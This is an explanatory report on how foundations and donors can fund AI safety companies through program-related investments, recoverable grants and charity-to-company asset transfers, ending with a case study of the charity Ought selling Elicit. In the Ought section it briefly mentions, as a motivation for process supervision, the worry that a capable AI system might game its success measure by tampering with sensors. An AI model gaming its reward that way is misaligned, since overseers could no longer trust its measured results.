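Donors such as foundations and wealthy individuals can also buy shares in a safety company, lend to it, or make it a recoverable grant, which the company repays only if agreed conditions are met. US law treats a loan or share purchase by a US private foundation as a program-related investment (PRI) if the foundation makes it mainly for a charitable purpose rather than for profit.

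### The three tests for a PRI

A foundation normally has to invest prudently, because the income pays for its later grants. If its managers neglect ordinary business care and endanger its charitable work, section 4944 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a tax of 10% of the amount invested. Shares in a new company with no customers could easily look imprudent. A PRI escapes this tax if it meets three tests, which the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* sets out for auditors:

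- The primary purpose must be charitable, scientific, educational or another purpose on the statutory list. The investment must significantly further the foundation's work, and the foundation would not have made it for any other reason.
- Earning income or a rise in value must not be a significant purpose.
- Influencing legislation or an election must not be a purpose at all.

A foundation may make a profit on a PRI. For the income test, the IRS considers whether investors who only wanted profit would have accepted the same terms. Spending the profit on charity is not enough to make an investment a PRI. In an example from Missouri Southern State University's *Federal Regulations*, a copy of the older rules, a foundation buys $100,000 of a corporation's shares and uses the dividends for its charitable work. The purchase does not qualify because the investment itself does not further the foundation's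 mission.

The US Treasury added nine examples of program-related investments in the Federal Register (2016), and one is fairly close to safety research. In it, a drug company could develop a vaccine within ten years for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries, but the expected return is too low for any commercial firm to invest. A foundation buys common shares in the company's subsidiary that will develop the vaccine, on the condition that the subsidiary sells it to poor people at a price they can afford and publishes its research promptly. The subsidiary may patent the vaccine and charge other buyers the market price. A foundation could probably buy shares in a company that tests AI models for deception on similar terms, with the company publishing its methods and giving academic researchers free access.

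Being a public benefit corporation doesn't help a company qualify for a program-related investment (PRI). The Treasury declined to write examples about benefit corporations because that status would not change the result. A foundation doesn't need IRS approval before making a PRI.

The income test is hardest to meet for companies that investors want to fund. In another of the 2016 examples, a foundation buys shares in a recycling business on the same terms as a few environmentally minded investors, but only after the business has failed to find enough of them. If several venture firms are competing to fund a safety startup, a foundation would struggle to explain how its purchase differs from theirs. The Conversation's *What's a program-related investment?* describes PRIs as most suitable for organizations that private investors are unlikely to back. In AI safety, that would mean companies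 whose research is valuable but hard to sell.

### Payout rules and returned money

A private foundation must usually pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. A PRI counts toward this requirement just as a grant does, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A foundation with $100 million in investment assets would have to pay out about $5 million, so if it made a $1 million PRI, it would need to make only about $4 million in grants.

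When the foundation gets the money back, its required payout for the next year rises by the amount returned, as the magazine Financial Advisor explains. If the $1 million were repaid, the foundation in the example would have to pay out about $6 million instead of $5 million. It could spend the extra $1 million on grants or another PRI. The foundation pays a 1.39% tax on any profit and adds the rest to its other assets.

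If the company fails, the foundation loses its money but owes no penalty, because the IRS judges an investment by what the managers knew when they made it. Program-related investments (PRIs) also don't count toward the 20% limit on a foundation's stake in a business, according to Adler & Colvin's *Legal Explanation of Program-Related Investments*. A foundation could therefore use a PRI to own half of a safety company.

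### What a foundation must check

A foundation that funds a company must follow a procedure called expenditure responsibility. It investigates the company first, to a depth that depends on the size of the grant and the company's record. It then obtains a written commitment from an officer or director. The IRS's *Terms of program-related investments* requires the company to promise that it will:

- use the money only for the agreed purpose and repay whatever it spends on anything else;
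- send a full financial report and a statement of compliance at least once a year;
- keep proper books and let the foundation inspect them;
- spend none of the money on lobbying or elections.

The foundation reports on the money to the IRS each year. A safety company would have to use other funds to campaign for AI regulation.

The promise to repay is weaker when the foundation buys shares, because the law limits how much a company may pay back to shareholders. If a safety company spent a $1 million PRI on an advertising product and had no cash left, the foundation might recover very little. The foundation would also have to determine whether the investment still counted as a PRI. An investment can lose that status after a critical change, such as starting to serve the private interests of the foundation's managers. The tax then applies no earlier than 30 days after the foundation learns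 of the change.

Lawyers must also check for self-dealing, or transactions that benefit the foundation's insiders. A donor who owns shares in a startup could gain if the donor's foundation invested in it, and the self-dealing rules would apply even if the investment qualified as program-related.

### How a recoverable grant works

The parties to a recoverable grant decide what triggers repayment, such as a funding round above a certain size, a sale of the company or a level of revenue. Suppose a company receives $500,000 and agrees to repay 5% of its yearly revenue above $1 million until it has returned the whole sum. With revenue of $3 million a year, it would pay $100,000 a year for five years. If its revenue never passed $1 million, it would owe nothing.

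A funding round is a more awkward trigger for repayment. If the company raised $2 million and had to repay $500,000 at once, a quarter of the new investors' money would go to an earlier donor. Some investors would refuse these terms or ask the donor to wait.

A borrower owes the money whether or not the business succeeds, usually with interest. If the borrower goes bankrupt, the lender can claim a share of what is left. A funder that makes a recoverable grant normally has no claim until the event that triggers repayment occurs.

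The accounting treatment depends mainly on how likely repayment is. A funder that expects its money back usually records an asset, less expected losses. If repayment is unlikely, the funder can record the whole sum as a grant expense and any later repayment as income. The recipient usually records a liability if it will probably have to repay. Otherwise it can record income and disclose the possible repayment in a note. Auditors may disagree about intermediate cases, so it helps to settle the treatment before signing.

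Forgivable loans resemble recoverable grants, and foundations have made them as PRIs. The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201821005* (2018) approved a foundation's program of loans to nonprofits and companies, including loans that the foundation could partly forgive. Only the foundation that requested the ruling can rely on it, but it suggests how the IRS might view a similar deal.

### One million dollars in three forms

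A foundation with $1 million for a new safety company could give the money as an ordinary grant. It could instead make a recoverable grant, which the company would repay without interest if a buyer acquired the company for at least $10 million. Or it could make a PRI by buying 1 million common shares at $1 each, for 10% of the company. If investors later paid $5 million for 2.5 million new preferred shares, the foundation's stake would fall to 8%.

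| Outcome | Grant | Recoverable grant | PRI in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company closes with nothing left | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A buyer pays $12 million | $0 | $1 million | $700,000 |
| A buyer pays $500 million | $0 | $1 million | About $39.5 million after tax |

The table shows how much the foundation can spend again. In the $12 million sale, the later investors take their $5 million first, which leaves 70 cents for each of the 10 million common shares. The foundation would have done better with the recoverable grant. In the $500 million sale, every share is worth $40. The foundation must add $1 million of the proceeds to the following year's payout and can keep the other $38.5 million to support future grants.

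The chance of a large gain also affects whether the purchase qualifies as a PRI. With a 15% chance of the $12 million sale and a 1% chance of the $500 million sale, the shares would return about $500,000 on average. Profit-seeking investors would refuse those terms, which supports the foundation's case that the purchase is a PRI. If the chance of the large sale were 5%, the average return would be about $2.1 million, and a venture firm might buy the same shares.

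### Who has funded safety companies this way

Clearly documented PRIs in AI safety are rare, if any exist. The best-documented donor money for companies comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of it seems to be gifts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends where his money should go, decides case by case whether a company gets a non-dilutive grant or an investment. A separate public benefit corporation, Survival and Flourishing Corp, passes the grants on to the companies. Its template letter, *Grant Funding Award*, describes the money as "non-investment" funding for a stated purpose and contains no terms for repayment or shares. These grants are not PRIs, because they come from an individual and buy nothing.

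In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $53,000 for Seldon Lab, $186,000 for Ulyssean PBC, $160,000 for Augur LLC and $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. These made up about 3% of the $34.33 million in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Seldon's money was non-dilutive, so it was a gift. The announcement lists the other three under "general support" without specifying whether the money was a grant or an investment.

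Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has recommended both grants and investments, but the documented investments are outside AI safety. Good Ventures reports that in 2020 Good Ventures LLC invested in Icosavax, which was developing a COVID-19 vaccine, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Only private foundations need the PRI exception, and a limited liability company is not normally one, so this was probably an ordinary investment with a charitable motive. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $210,000 investment in Riboscience to test a COVID-19 drug.

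Halcyon Futures and Macroscopic Ventures appear to make ordinary investments in companies. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, so it has little reason to use a US tax category. Manifund mostly passes on donations, such as those to Luthien's nonprofit. It also helps run an incubator that gives startups seed funding and makes grants only as an exception, to committed nonprofits. None of this money is publicly identified as a PRI or a recoverable grant.

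Adler & Colvin describe a better-documented PRI from conservation, in which a private foundation asked the IRS about buying a stake in a company that would finance environmentally oriented businesses. The company aimed to earn a return for its investors and show a clear environmental benefit from each investment. It could fund only businesses that met its environmental guidelines, and a committee that included representatives of conservation charities examined each deal. The foundation said the expected return alone was too low to justify the risk. The IRS accepted the purchase as a PRI, even though the foundation hoped to earn something. A fund for safety companies could copy most of this, with independent safety researchers on the committee.

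### Grants that become equity

Founders often need money before they know whether their research could become a product. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has proposed that donors or investors pay for a six-month exploration period. The money would become equity if the founders then start a public benefit corporation, or a donation if they start a nonprofit. Hobbhahn thought that a few programs, including Seldon's accelerator and Fifty Years' 5050, already came close to this.

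The funder and the recipients would need to agree on the conversion terms at the start. For example, a funder could give three researchers $150,000 and agree that, if they form a company, the money will become a SAFE with a $5 million cap. The funder would then own at least 3% of the company just before its next round. Without such terms, the two sides would have to negotiate a price after the researchers had spent the money, when they might have no other offers.

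This arrangement might have helped Coordinal's founders while they were undecided, but they and the funder would still have had a financial incentive to favor a company. Both would own shares only if the founders chose one. A funder could remove its own incentive by promising to give any shares to an independent charity.

Tax law also makes it hard to wait six months before deciding whether a payment was a gift or an investment. A private foundation would probably have to design the deal as a PRI from the start, since the IRS judges the purpose at the time of investment. An individual donor would have trouble deducting a gift that might still turn into shares. The arrangement is simplest for venture investors and for donors who don't need a deduction.

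### Who benefits, and who judges

A plain grant to a company can enrich its owners. If the company in the example took $1 million as a grant and later sold for $500 million, the founders and investors would keep all the proceeds. US law allows private owners to benefit if this is incidental to the charitable purpose. Funders can demand something for the public in return. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants require recipients by default to release their intellectual property under open licences, with exceptions for work that openness would make less effective. Open licensing reduces the subsidy to the owners, but it may put off investors who want the company to keep its code private.

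Taking shares gives the charity part of the gain but creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a foundation owns 10% of a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, and a nonprofit asks the foundation for money to build a free alternative. If the alternative is good, the foundation's shares may lose value. The foundation would face a similar conflict if a researcher asked for money to test whether the company's software works. The conflict matters more in AI safety than in most fields because so few donors fund the field.

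Secrecy makes such conflicts harder for outsiders to judge. When Open Philanthropy invested in the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods in 2016, it agreed not to disclose the terms. According to Open Philanthropy's *Impossible Foods* (2017), the company's staff also reviewed the page about the investment before publication. Startups often ask for such confidentiality, but it means other grantees don't know how much their funder stands to gain.

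A foundation can limit the conflict by publishing its holdings and keeping the people who manage them out of related grant decisions. It can also agree in advance when it will sell, for example, once the company can raise enough money from ordinary investors. The Treasury regards an exit condition tied to the charitable purpose as important evidence that an investment is a PRI, although it doesn't require one.

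Setting up a PRI may not be worth the legal fees for a small investment. If lawyers charged $30,000, the fee would be 20% of a $150,000 investment but only 0.6% of a $5 million one. The foundation would also have to monitor the company and file reports, and it would most likely get nothing back. A donor like Tallinn can avoid these costs by investing personally or giving the money away, which is probably one reason PRIs are hard to find in AI safety.

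## Moving a charity's assets into a company: legal forms, valuation and approval

Investors, and donors who want shares, need a company to put money into, so a charity that wants their money has to move some of its work into one. US law allows this if the charity gets fair value for what it transfers and keeps using its assets for its charitable purposes.

Suppose a California charity has built software that monitors AI agents, and two of its five directors want to start a company to sell it. They could do this in several ways, which differ in who runs the work afterwards and how much tax the charity pays.

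### Four legal forms

The charity could set up a subsidiary that it controls and let investors buy a minority of the shares. It could license its software to the founders' company for a fee, or sell the software to that company and keep its other projects. In a full conversion, the company would take over everything, including contracts and debts, and the charity would close or become a grantmaker.

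| Form | Who controls the work | Who can invest | What the charity receives | Tax on the charity's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled subsidiary | The charity | Investors who accept a minority of the votes | Dividends, royalties and the price of any shares it sells | None on dividends, but sometimes on royalties, rent and interest |
| Licence | The company, within the licence's terms | Anyone, but some investors will want the company to own the software | Royalties | Usually none, unless the charity owns more than half of the company |
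| Sale to an independent company | The company | Anyone | Cash, shares or both | Usually none |
| Full conversion | The company | Anyone | Cash, shares or relief from its debts | Usually none |

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* forbids mergers between Delaware nonprofits and Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so the PBC has to acquire the charity's assets instead.

Section 512 of the Internal Revenue Code excludes dividends, royalties, interest and most gains from selling property from a charity's taxable business income. In the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201644019* (2016), for example, an organization owed no business income tax on a one-off sale of assets or on trademark royalties at a market rate.

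A charity usually owes no tax on royalties, rent and interest, but subsection 512(b)(13) makes an exception when they come from a company in which the charity holds more than half of the shares. For example, if a company makes a profit of $500,000 and then pays the charity a royalty of $100,000, the royalty reduces the company's taxable profit and saves it $21,000 at the federal rate of 21%. A charity that owns 40% of the company owes nothing on the royalty, but one that owns 60% may owe $21,000, which would cancel the saving. Without this exception, a charity could take a subsidiary's profits as royalties and nobody would pay tax on them. Dividends don't need the same treatment because the subsidiary has already paid tax on the profits they come from.

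The exception applies only to the extent that the payment reduces income that would be unrelated to the charity's mission if the charity earned it directly. A subsidiary that tests AI models for dangerous behavior might therefore pay its parent a royalty without causing any tax, but one that sells general office software probably could not.

A licence can also threaten the charity's exemption if the charity gives up too much control. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017) describes a nonprofit that lost its exemption after it leased its hospital to a for-profit operator and kept only an advisory role, without access to the operator's books. The lease required the operator to have a charity care policy, but the nonprofit couldn't enforce a standard of community benefit. A safety charity that licenses all its work to one company should at least keep the right to inspect the accounts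 and to end the licence if the company breaks its terms.

### Partnerships with investors

A charity can also form a partnership with an investor, or a limited liability company that the IRS treats as a partnership. The IRS then counts the partnership's activities as the charity's own. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) compares two charities that each put all their operating assets, including a hospital, into a joint venture with a for-profit hospital company.

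One charity keeps its tax exemption. It appoints three of the venture's five directors, and the venture's documents require the directors to put the community's health ahead of profit. An unrelated firm manages the hospital.

The other charity loses its exemption. It appoints three of six directors, so it can't start a new program without a vote from the for-profit side. The documents don't require the hospital to serve people who can't pay. A subsidiary of the for-profit partner manages the hospital and can renew its own contract, and the top two executives used to work for that partner.

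OpenAI's 2019 partnership had protections like those of the charity that kept its tax exemption. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and the mission came before profit.

A charity can sometimes share control of a side project equally with a company. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004), a university and a video-training company each own half of a venture that teaches seminars to schoolteachers, and each appoints three directors. The university keeps its exemption because the venture is an insubstantial part of its activities. It owes no tax on its share of the income because the seminars further its educational purpose and it alone approves the curriculum and instructors. An AI safety charity could probably use a similar venture to teach a course on testing AI models, but putting its whole laboratory into a venture with an evenly divided board would be risky.

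Most venture investors prefer to buy shares in a corporation, and the IRS usually treats a corporation as separate from its owner. In the 2016 letter ruling, the IRS accepted a subsidiary as separate because it conducted real business and did its own strategic planning. A charity that runs its subsidiary like one of its own departments weakens the case for treating the two as separate.

### Trading subsidiaries in the UK

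Many UK charities own companies, usually to save tax on sales. A charity can normally sell services that directly further its purposes tax-free, according to *Does your charity need a trading subsidiary?* by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. A charity with an income above £320,000 can also make up to £80,000 a year of other sales tax-free, according to NCVO's *Charity trading and tax*. If it exceeds that limit, it owes tax on all of the profit from those other sales.

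A trading subsidiary can make the sales instead. It gives its profits to the charity under the Gift Aid scheme and deducts the gift from its taxable profit. *Trading subsidiaries* (2025), by the Scottish charity regulator OSCR, describes this kind of income as the main reason for having such a company. But a company that gives away all its profits has nothing left for outside shareholders, so a UK safety charity that wanted venture capital would need a company that could keep its profits or pay dividends.

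### Private benefit and excess benefit

US charity law distinguishes private inurement from private benefit, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains. Private inurement occurs when insiders, meaning people with control or influence over a charity, take its money or property without giving fair value. The law forbids any amount of it. Private benefit can go to anyone, including an investor with no earlier connection to the charity, and the IRS tolerates it if it is incidental to the charity's public purpose.

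If the founders' company bought the monitoring software for half its value, the founders' gain would be private inurement and the outside investors' gain would be private benefit. Either could cause the charity to lose its tax exemption.

Anclote Psychiatric Center, a Florida charity, lost its tax exemption after selling its hospital in 1983 to a company that its own board members had formed. The board wanted money for expansion and research, and thought there were few other buyers. It hired an appraiser and set a price of $4.5 million plus the hospital's debts. The US Tax Court found the price almost $1.2 million too low and outside any reasonable range, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Backs Decision to Revoke Charity's Status* (1998). The IRS revoked the exemption eight years after the sale, retroactive to 1983.

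Revoking a charity's tax exemption hurts the charity and may let insiders keep what they gained. Section 4958 of the tax code, which Congress added in 1996, taxes the insiders, whether or not the charity also loses its exemption. The tax is based on the excess benefit, which is the difference between the value an insider receives and the value the charity gets in return.

If the software was worth $1.5 million and the founders' company paid $1 million, the excess benefit would be $500,000. The first tax would be 25% of that, or $125,000. If nobody corrected the deal in time, a further tax of 200% would add $1 million. A director who knowingly approved the deal could owe another 10%, or $50,000, but the law caps this tax at $20,000 per transaction. Directors who relied on written advice from a lawyer, an accountant or an independent valuer have a defense.

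Section 4958 would still cover the founders if they resigned from the board just before the sale, because it applies to anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years. It also applies to companies in which such people hold more than 35% of the votes. To correct an excess benefit, the insiders must pay the charity in cash, not with a promissory note, or return the property if the charity agrees, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019).

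The law is stricter for private foundations. An insider who buys property from one owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved, even when the price is fair. On a $1 million purchase, the buyer would owe $100,000, plus another $2 million if nobody reversed the purchase in time. The IRS presumes that a 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, usually by showing broad public support. A safety charity that depends on one donor should check its status before its founders try to buy anything from it.

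### The transfer, step by step

The charity should first separate the directors who have a conflict of interest from those who don't. The two founders may answer the board's questions but should leave the room before the others debate and vote. A third director would also have to step aside if she were married to one of the founders, worked under one or expected to receive shares. The remaining directors need their own lawyer, because the founders' lawyer will be negotiating against them. At Ought, three directors without conflicts approved the sale to Elicit.

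The directors then list what the charity owns, which might include code, test data, unpublished results, patents, customer contracts and the product's name. They check whether the charity has the right to sell each item. A contractor may never have signed over the copyright in some of the code, and a university may have a claim on work by one of its staff. The charity may want to keep the test data, or the right to keep using the software in its own research. The charity's staff are not on the list, since each of them decides whether to accept a job at the company.

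Next, the directors obtain a valuation. The federal regulations accept a current independent appraisal, such as the one Apollo Research obtained, or offers from an open and competitive sale. If directors without conflicts approve the transfer in advance, rely on this evidence and record their reasons in time, the IRS must presume that the price was fair unless it has strong enough evidence to the contrary. The record is due within 60 days or before the directors' next meeting, whichever is later.

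This presumption is especially useful for a startup, whose value may change greatly within a year. If the contract fixes the price, the IRS can normally use only facts that existed when the parties signed it. If the company sold for $500 million five years later, that alone would not show that the charity had received too little.

The directors must also decide whether to accept cash or shares. Cash is safe and the charity can spend it immediately, but a new company may not have any until investors fund it. Shares let the charity gain if the company succeeds, but they may become worthless. The directors can also accept a mix, such as $300,000 in cash and the rest in shares.

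Grants for a stated purpose remain tied to that purpose. Suppose a foundation gave the charity $250,000 for a free version of the monitoring software, and the charity has spent $150,000 of it. The company can't use the remaining $100,000 as general funds. The charity could finish the free version itself, pay the company a fair price to finish it, ask the foundation to change the purpose, or return the money. If the grant required an open licence, the company may still buy the copyright, but it can't stop others from using code the charity has already released.

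The charity may also have to notify state officials of the transfer. California Corporations Code section 5913 requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the usual course of its activities. The charity in the example would have to give notice if the software was nearly all it had, but perhaps not if it also ran a large training program. Nonprofit hospitals need the attorney general's written consent for many such deals under section 5914. A safety charity ordinarily doesn't, but the attorney general can still challenge a transfer in court. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions from OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring.

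Finally, the charity needs a plan for spending the proceeds on its own purpose, not just any charitable one. "The assets of the nonprofit must remain dedicated to the purpose of the nonprofit," Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget. A charity founded to make AI safer could use the money for safety grants, but not for an animal shelter.

A charity that remains open but inactive after transferring its assets risks losing its tax exemption. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201944012* (2019) revoked the exemption of a hospital charity that had stopped operating for charitable purposes after for-profit companies acquired its hospital. If the charity closes instead, its founding documents must direct its remaining assets to an exempt purpose.

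A charity that relies mainly on income from its shares may also lose the public support that made it a public charity. It would then become a private foundation, subject to the 20% limit on business holdings. Shares owned by the foundation's insiders count toward that limit, so if the founders were still on its board and held most of the company, the charity might have to sell nearly all of its stake.

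### Why early research is hard to value

Appraisers commonly value an asset by estimating its future income, the cost of replacing it, or the price that similar assets have sold for. All three methods work poorly for research that has never had a customer.

Replacing the monitoring software might take two engineers one year, at $200,000 each, plus $100,000 of computing power, for a total of $500,000. But this estimate assumes that the engineers know what to build. The charity may have spent two years finding out which approaches fail, and that knowledge would save a competitor a lot of money.

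The income method depends on a guess about the software's chance of success. If success would bring profits worth $20 million today, the software is worth $2 million at a 10% chance of success and $400,000 at a 2% chance. Nobody can say with much confidence which chance is right. Comparable sales help little, because few charities have sold safety software and the terms are often private.

Much of the value may also depend on the founders. The charity owns the code but can't force them to keep working on it, and California law voids most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. A buyer might pay very little for the code without the people who understand it. The founders can therefore fairly argue for a discount, but they would also benefit from it.

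A low valuation helps the founders and their investors at the charity's expense, because the charity receives less cash or fewer shares for its assets. The founders know more than the other directors about how well the software works, and the appraiser may have to rely on their forecasts. The directors without conflicts should therefore choose the appraiser themselves and ask to see any offers that investors have made. They can also negotiate a right to an extra payment if the company raises money at a much higher valuation within, say, a year. Part of that higher valuation would reflect the team and its later work, so the charity has no obvious claim to all of the increase.

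The best-known court case on such a valuation, which lasted for years, concerned Sta-Home, a group of charities that provided home nursing in rural Mississippi. In 1995, Sta-Home transferred its assets to new companies owned by its founders, the Caracci family. The companies took over Sta-Home's debts and paid nothing else. Two appraisals from the time of the transfer found that the debts exceeded the value of the assets.

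In 1999 the IRS claimed that the family and its companies had received an excess benefit of $18.5 million, and demanded about $256 million in taxes. The Tax Court reduced the excess benefit to about $5 million and the taxes to almost $70 million. In *Caracci v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006), the Fifth Circuit found no excess benefit. It noted that the IRS's expert had no experience of home nursing and had spent only two days in Mississippi.

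The appraisals and legal advice from 1995 helped the Caraccis, and so did Sta-Home's finances. The charities had a deficit of $1.4 million, had failed to find a hospital to buy them, and earned almost all their income from government insurance programs that left no room for profit. This made it believable that the business was worth less than its debts. A safety charity would find this much harder to argue if investors were already competing to fund the founders' company.

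### What happens to a 20% stake

Suppose the appraiser values the monitoring software at $1 million, and the charity accepts 2 million of the new company's 10 million shares instead of cash. The exchange is fair only if the shares are worth 50 cents each, which makes the whole company worth $5 million. But the company has no assets apart from the software, so the other $4 million has to come from the founders' skills and future work. The directors need to question that $4 million as carefully as the value of the software. They could also ask for the founders' shares to vest over four years, so that a founder who leaves after a month does not keep a large stake.

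The charity's percentage then shrinks as the company issues more shares.

| Event | Total shares afterwards | Charity's stake |
|---|---|---|
| The company starts | 10 million | 20% |
| Investors buy 20% for $2 million | 12.5 million | 16% |
| Investors buy 18% for $9 million | 15.24 million | 13.1% |
| The company sets aside 10% for staff options | 16.94 million | 11.8% |

Each event multiplies the charity's stake by the share of the company that the new owners don't get, so the charity's final stake is 20% × 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.90 = 11.8%. The order of the events doesn't affect the result.

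The charity's smaller percentage may still be worth more. The second group of investors paid about $3.28 a share, and at that price the charity's 2 million shares would be worth $6.6 million. But the investors hold preferred shares, so if the company sold for $11 million, the investors would receive all of it and the charity nothing. The company would have to sell for about $17 million for the charity to receive $1 million, which is what the software was worth at the start. If it sold for $100 million, the charity would receive $11.8 million. These figures assume that staff use all their options, and they ignore what staff pay for the shares.

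The charity could keep its 20% through both funding rounds by buying a fifth of the new shares each time, but this would cost $2.2 million. It could instead negotiate a promise that its stake won't fall below 20% until the company has raised a certain amount. Universities sometimes get such terms when researchers start companies with university inventions. Later investors may dislike the promise because it dilutes the founders more, and they want the founders to stay motivated.

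### What the charity can enforce in a PBC

If the company is a Delaware PBC, its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, such as reducing the risk of serious harm from AI agents. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires the directors to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but it doesn't rank the three.

Directors have a lot of freedom in striking this balance. They satisfy their duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision isn't one that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. If a customer offered $2 million a year for a version of the monitoring software that hides its warnings from the public, the directors could refuse because secrecy would harm safety, or accept because the money would pay for more research. A court would probably uphold either decision. Owning shares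 in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking this balance.

Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balance. Under section 367, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The charity's 11.8% would be enough, if it could afford the lawyers. If it had sold the software for cash instead, it could not sue, even though its research had made the company possible.

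At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about its success and its own assessment of that success. Section 366 doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but the company's charter or bylaws can. A charity could ask for both as a condition of the transfer.

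A PBC can normally become an ordinary corporation if its board and holders of a majority of the votes approve, and a charity with an 11.8% stake couldn't stop that majority. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), an older version of the law, had a section on the votes required for certain charter amendments and mergers. The current section contains only the ban on mergers with nonprofits, so the usual rules for changing a charter apply.

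Courts have rarely ruled on how these rules work in practice. Delaware law can require the board of an ordinary listed company to sell to the highest bidder in certain takeovers. Dammann, the University of Texas professor, told Engadget in early 2025 that he was fairly confident this doesn't apply to PBCs, but Dorff noted that nobody had yet litigated the question. According to Dorff, a company's charter, bylaws and shareholder agreements can protect the mission much more strongly than the statute does. The charity can ask for such protections as a condition of handing over the software, but a small shareholder has much less power to obtain them later.

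## Ought and Elicit: a research charity that sold its product to a new company

Ought, a charity, built the research assistant Elicit partly to test an idea about AI safety on real users. In September 2023 it sold Elicit to a new company, which has since raised $31 million from investors. Ought has become nearly inactive.

### Reasoning in steps that people can check

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought after working at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. He wanted machine learning to help people think through hard questions. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the charity's main research question with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, and will probably fail. If the person could give tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes but seem to answer instantly, they could answer much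 harder questions. If each copy could call on 100 more, that would add another 10,000 copies.

Ought wanted to know which problems a group of people could solve if most of them saw only a small piece. It used the term "factored cognition" for breaking difficult reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. AI models could then learn to do these tasks by imitating people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on Ought's board, had made this approach central to his plan for training advanced AI safely.

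Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of training AI. Under outcome supervision, developers reward a system for its final results. An AI business adviser, for example, would learn from the profits that followed its advice. Under process supervision, developers check the steps the system takes, so the adviser would learn to give advice that a well-informed person finds sound before anyone knows the result. Ought preferred process supervision because some results, such as the effects of a policy after 30 years, arrive too late to learn from. It also feared that a very capable system would find ways to score well without doing what people want, such as tampering with the sensors that measure its success.

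In August 2022, Ought gave an example of such steps while answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. A user wants to know whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was receiving the real treatment. The system splits this into one question about the participants and one about the researchers. It then splits the first into whether there was a placebo and whether the participants knew they were getting it. At the lowest level, a model assesses whether a single paragraph mentions a placebo and identifies the relevant words. A person can check that answer without understanding the rest of the system.

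One reader worried that the models doing the small tasks might be misaligned. Ought answered that it could use smaller models with more precisely defined tasks, which would be easier to inspect and test. It didn't expect to eliminate end-to-end training, in which developers tune a whole system at once to improve its final score. Ought had already conceded in its essay that end-to-end training almost always gives a better score on any one measure, and that end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. Process supervision would therefore help only if structured systems performed well enough for people to choose them.

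### Why Ought built a product

Ought's early experiments didn't involve a product. The team wrote programs that let people split up questions, and tested step-by-step evaluation on arguments about movie reviews. In the 2022 session, Ought said that choosing the right task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, the team often couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong or the task was a poor test of it.

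Ought worked on literature review, a task that people already wanted help with. Someone who wanted to know whether iron supplements would do them good might define the question, search for papers, reject studies with the wrong participants or a high risk of bias, and combine the remaining results. Elicit automated parts of this work. By August 2022, when Ought had ten staff, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month.

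The team expected users who cared about careful reasoning to give it quicker and more realistic feedback than experiments could. It also thought alignment research would eventually have to work in practice, and hoped Elicit would show that a safer design could compete. Other developers might then copy the design out of self-interest. The team also liked building things.

But users might want features that taught Ought nothing about alignment, and they might have no use for an impressive research result. The team could also split problems into steps when a larger model would solve them more simply. Ought thought the product had helped its research on balance, but the staff member who described these risks expected "a harder time making good choices here if we were a for-profit." Elicit became a for-profit company 13 months later.

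*Iterated Decomposition*, which Ought published in January 2023, describes how the team improved a program for answering questions about scientific papers. The researchers started with a simple program, compared its answers with correct ones, and used a visual tool to find the step that had failed. They then split or changed that step and tried again. The new steps improved the answers mostly by helping models make better use of long texts. That was valuable for the product but is a weak argument for the method's safety, because newer models may need less of this help.

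### Grants and spending

Open Philanthropy gave Ought about $3.1 million in three grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, in 2018 its staff considered this kind of research important and neglected, and trusted Christiano's judgment of Ought's plans. Christiano was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a donor to Ought. Ought planned to start with concepts and prototypes, then do more applied work depending on the results. A move toward a product was therefore possible from the start, five years before Elicit raised money from investors.

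Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant data, lists a much larger 2022 grant for building Elicit but doesn't name the funder. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023), published less than three months before Elicit announced its seed round, records another grant.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years |
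| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 |
| May 2022 | Not named | $5 million |
| July 2023 (published) | Future of Life Institute | $358,000 |

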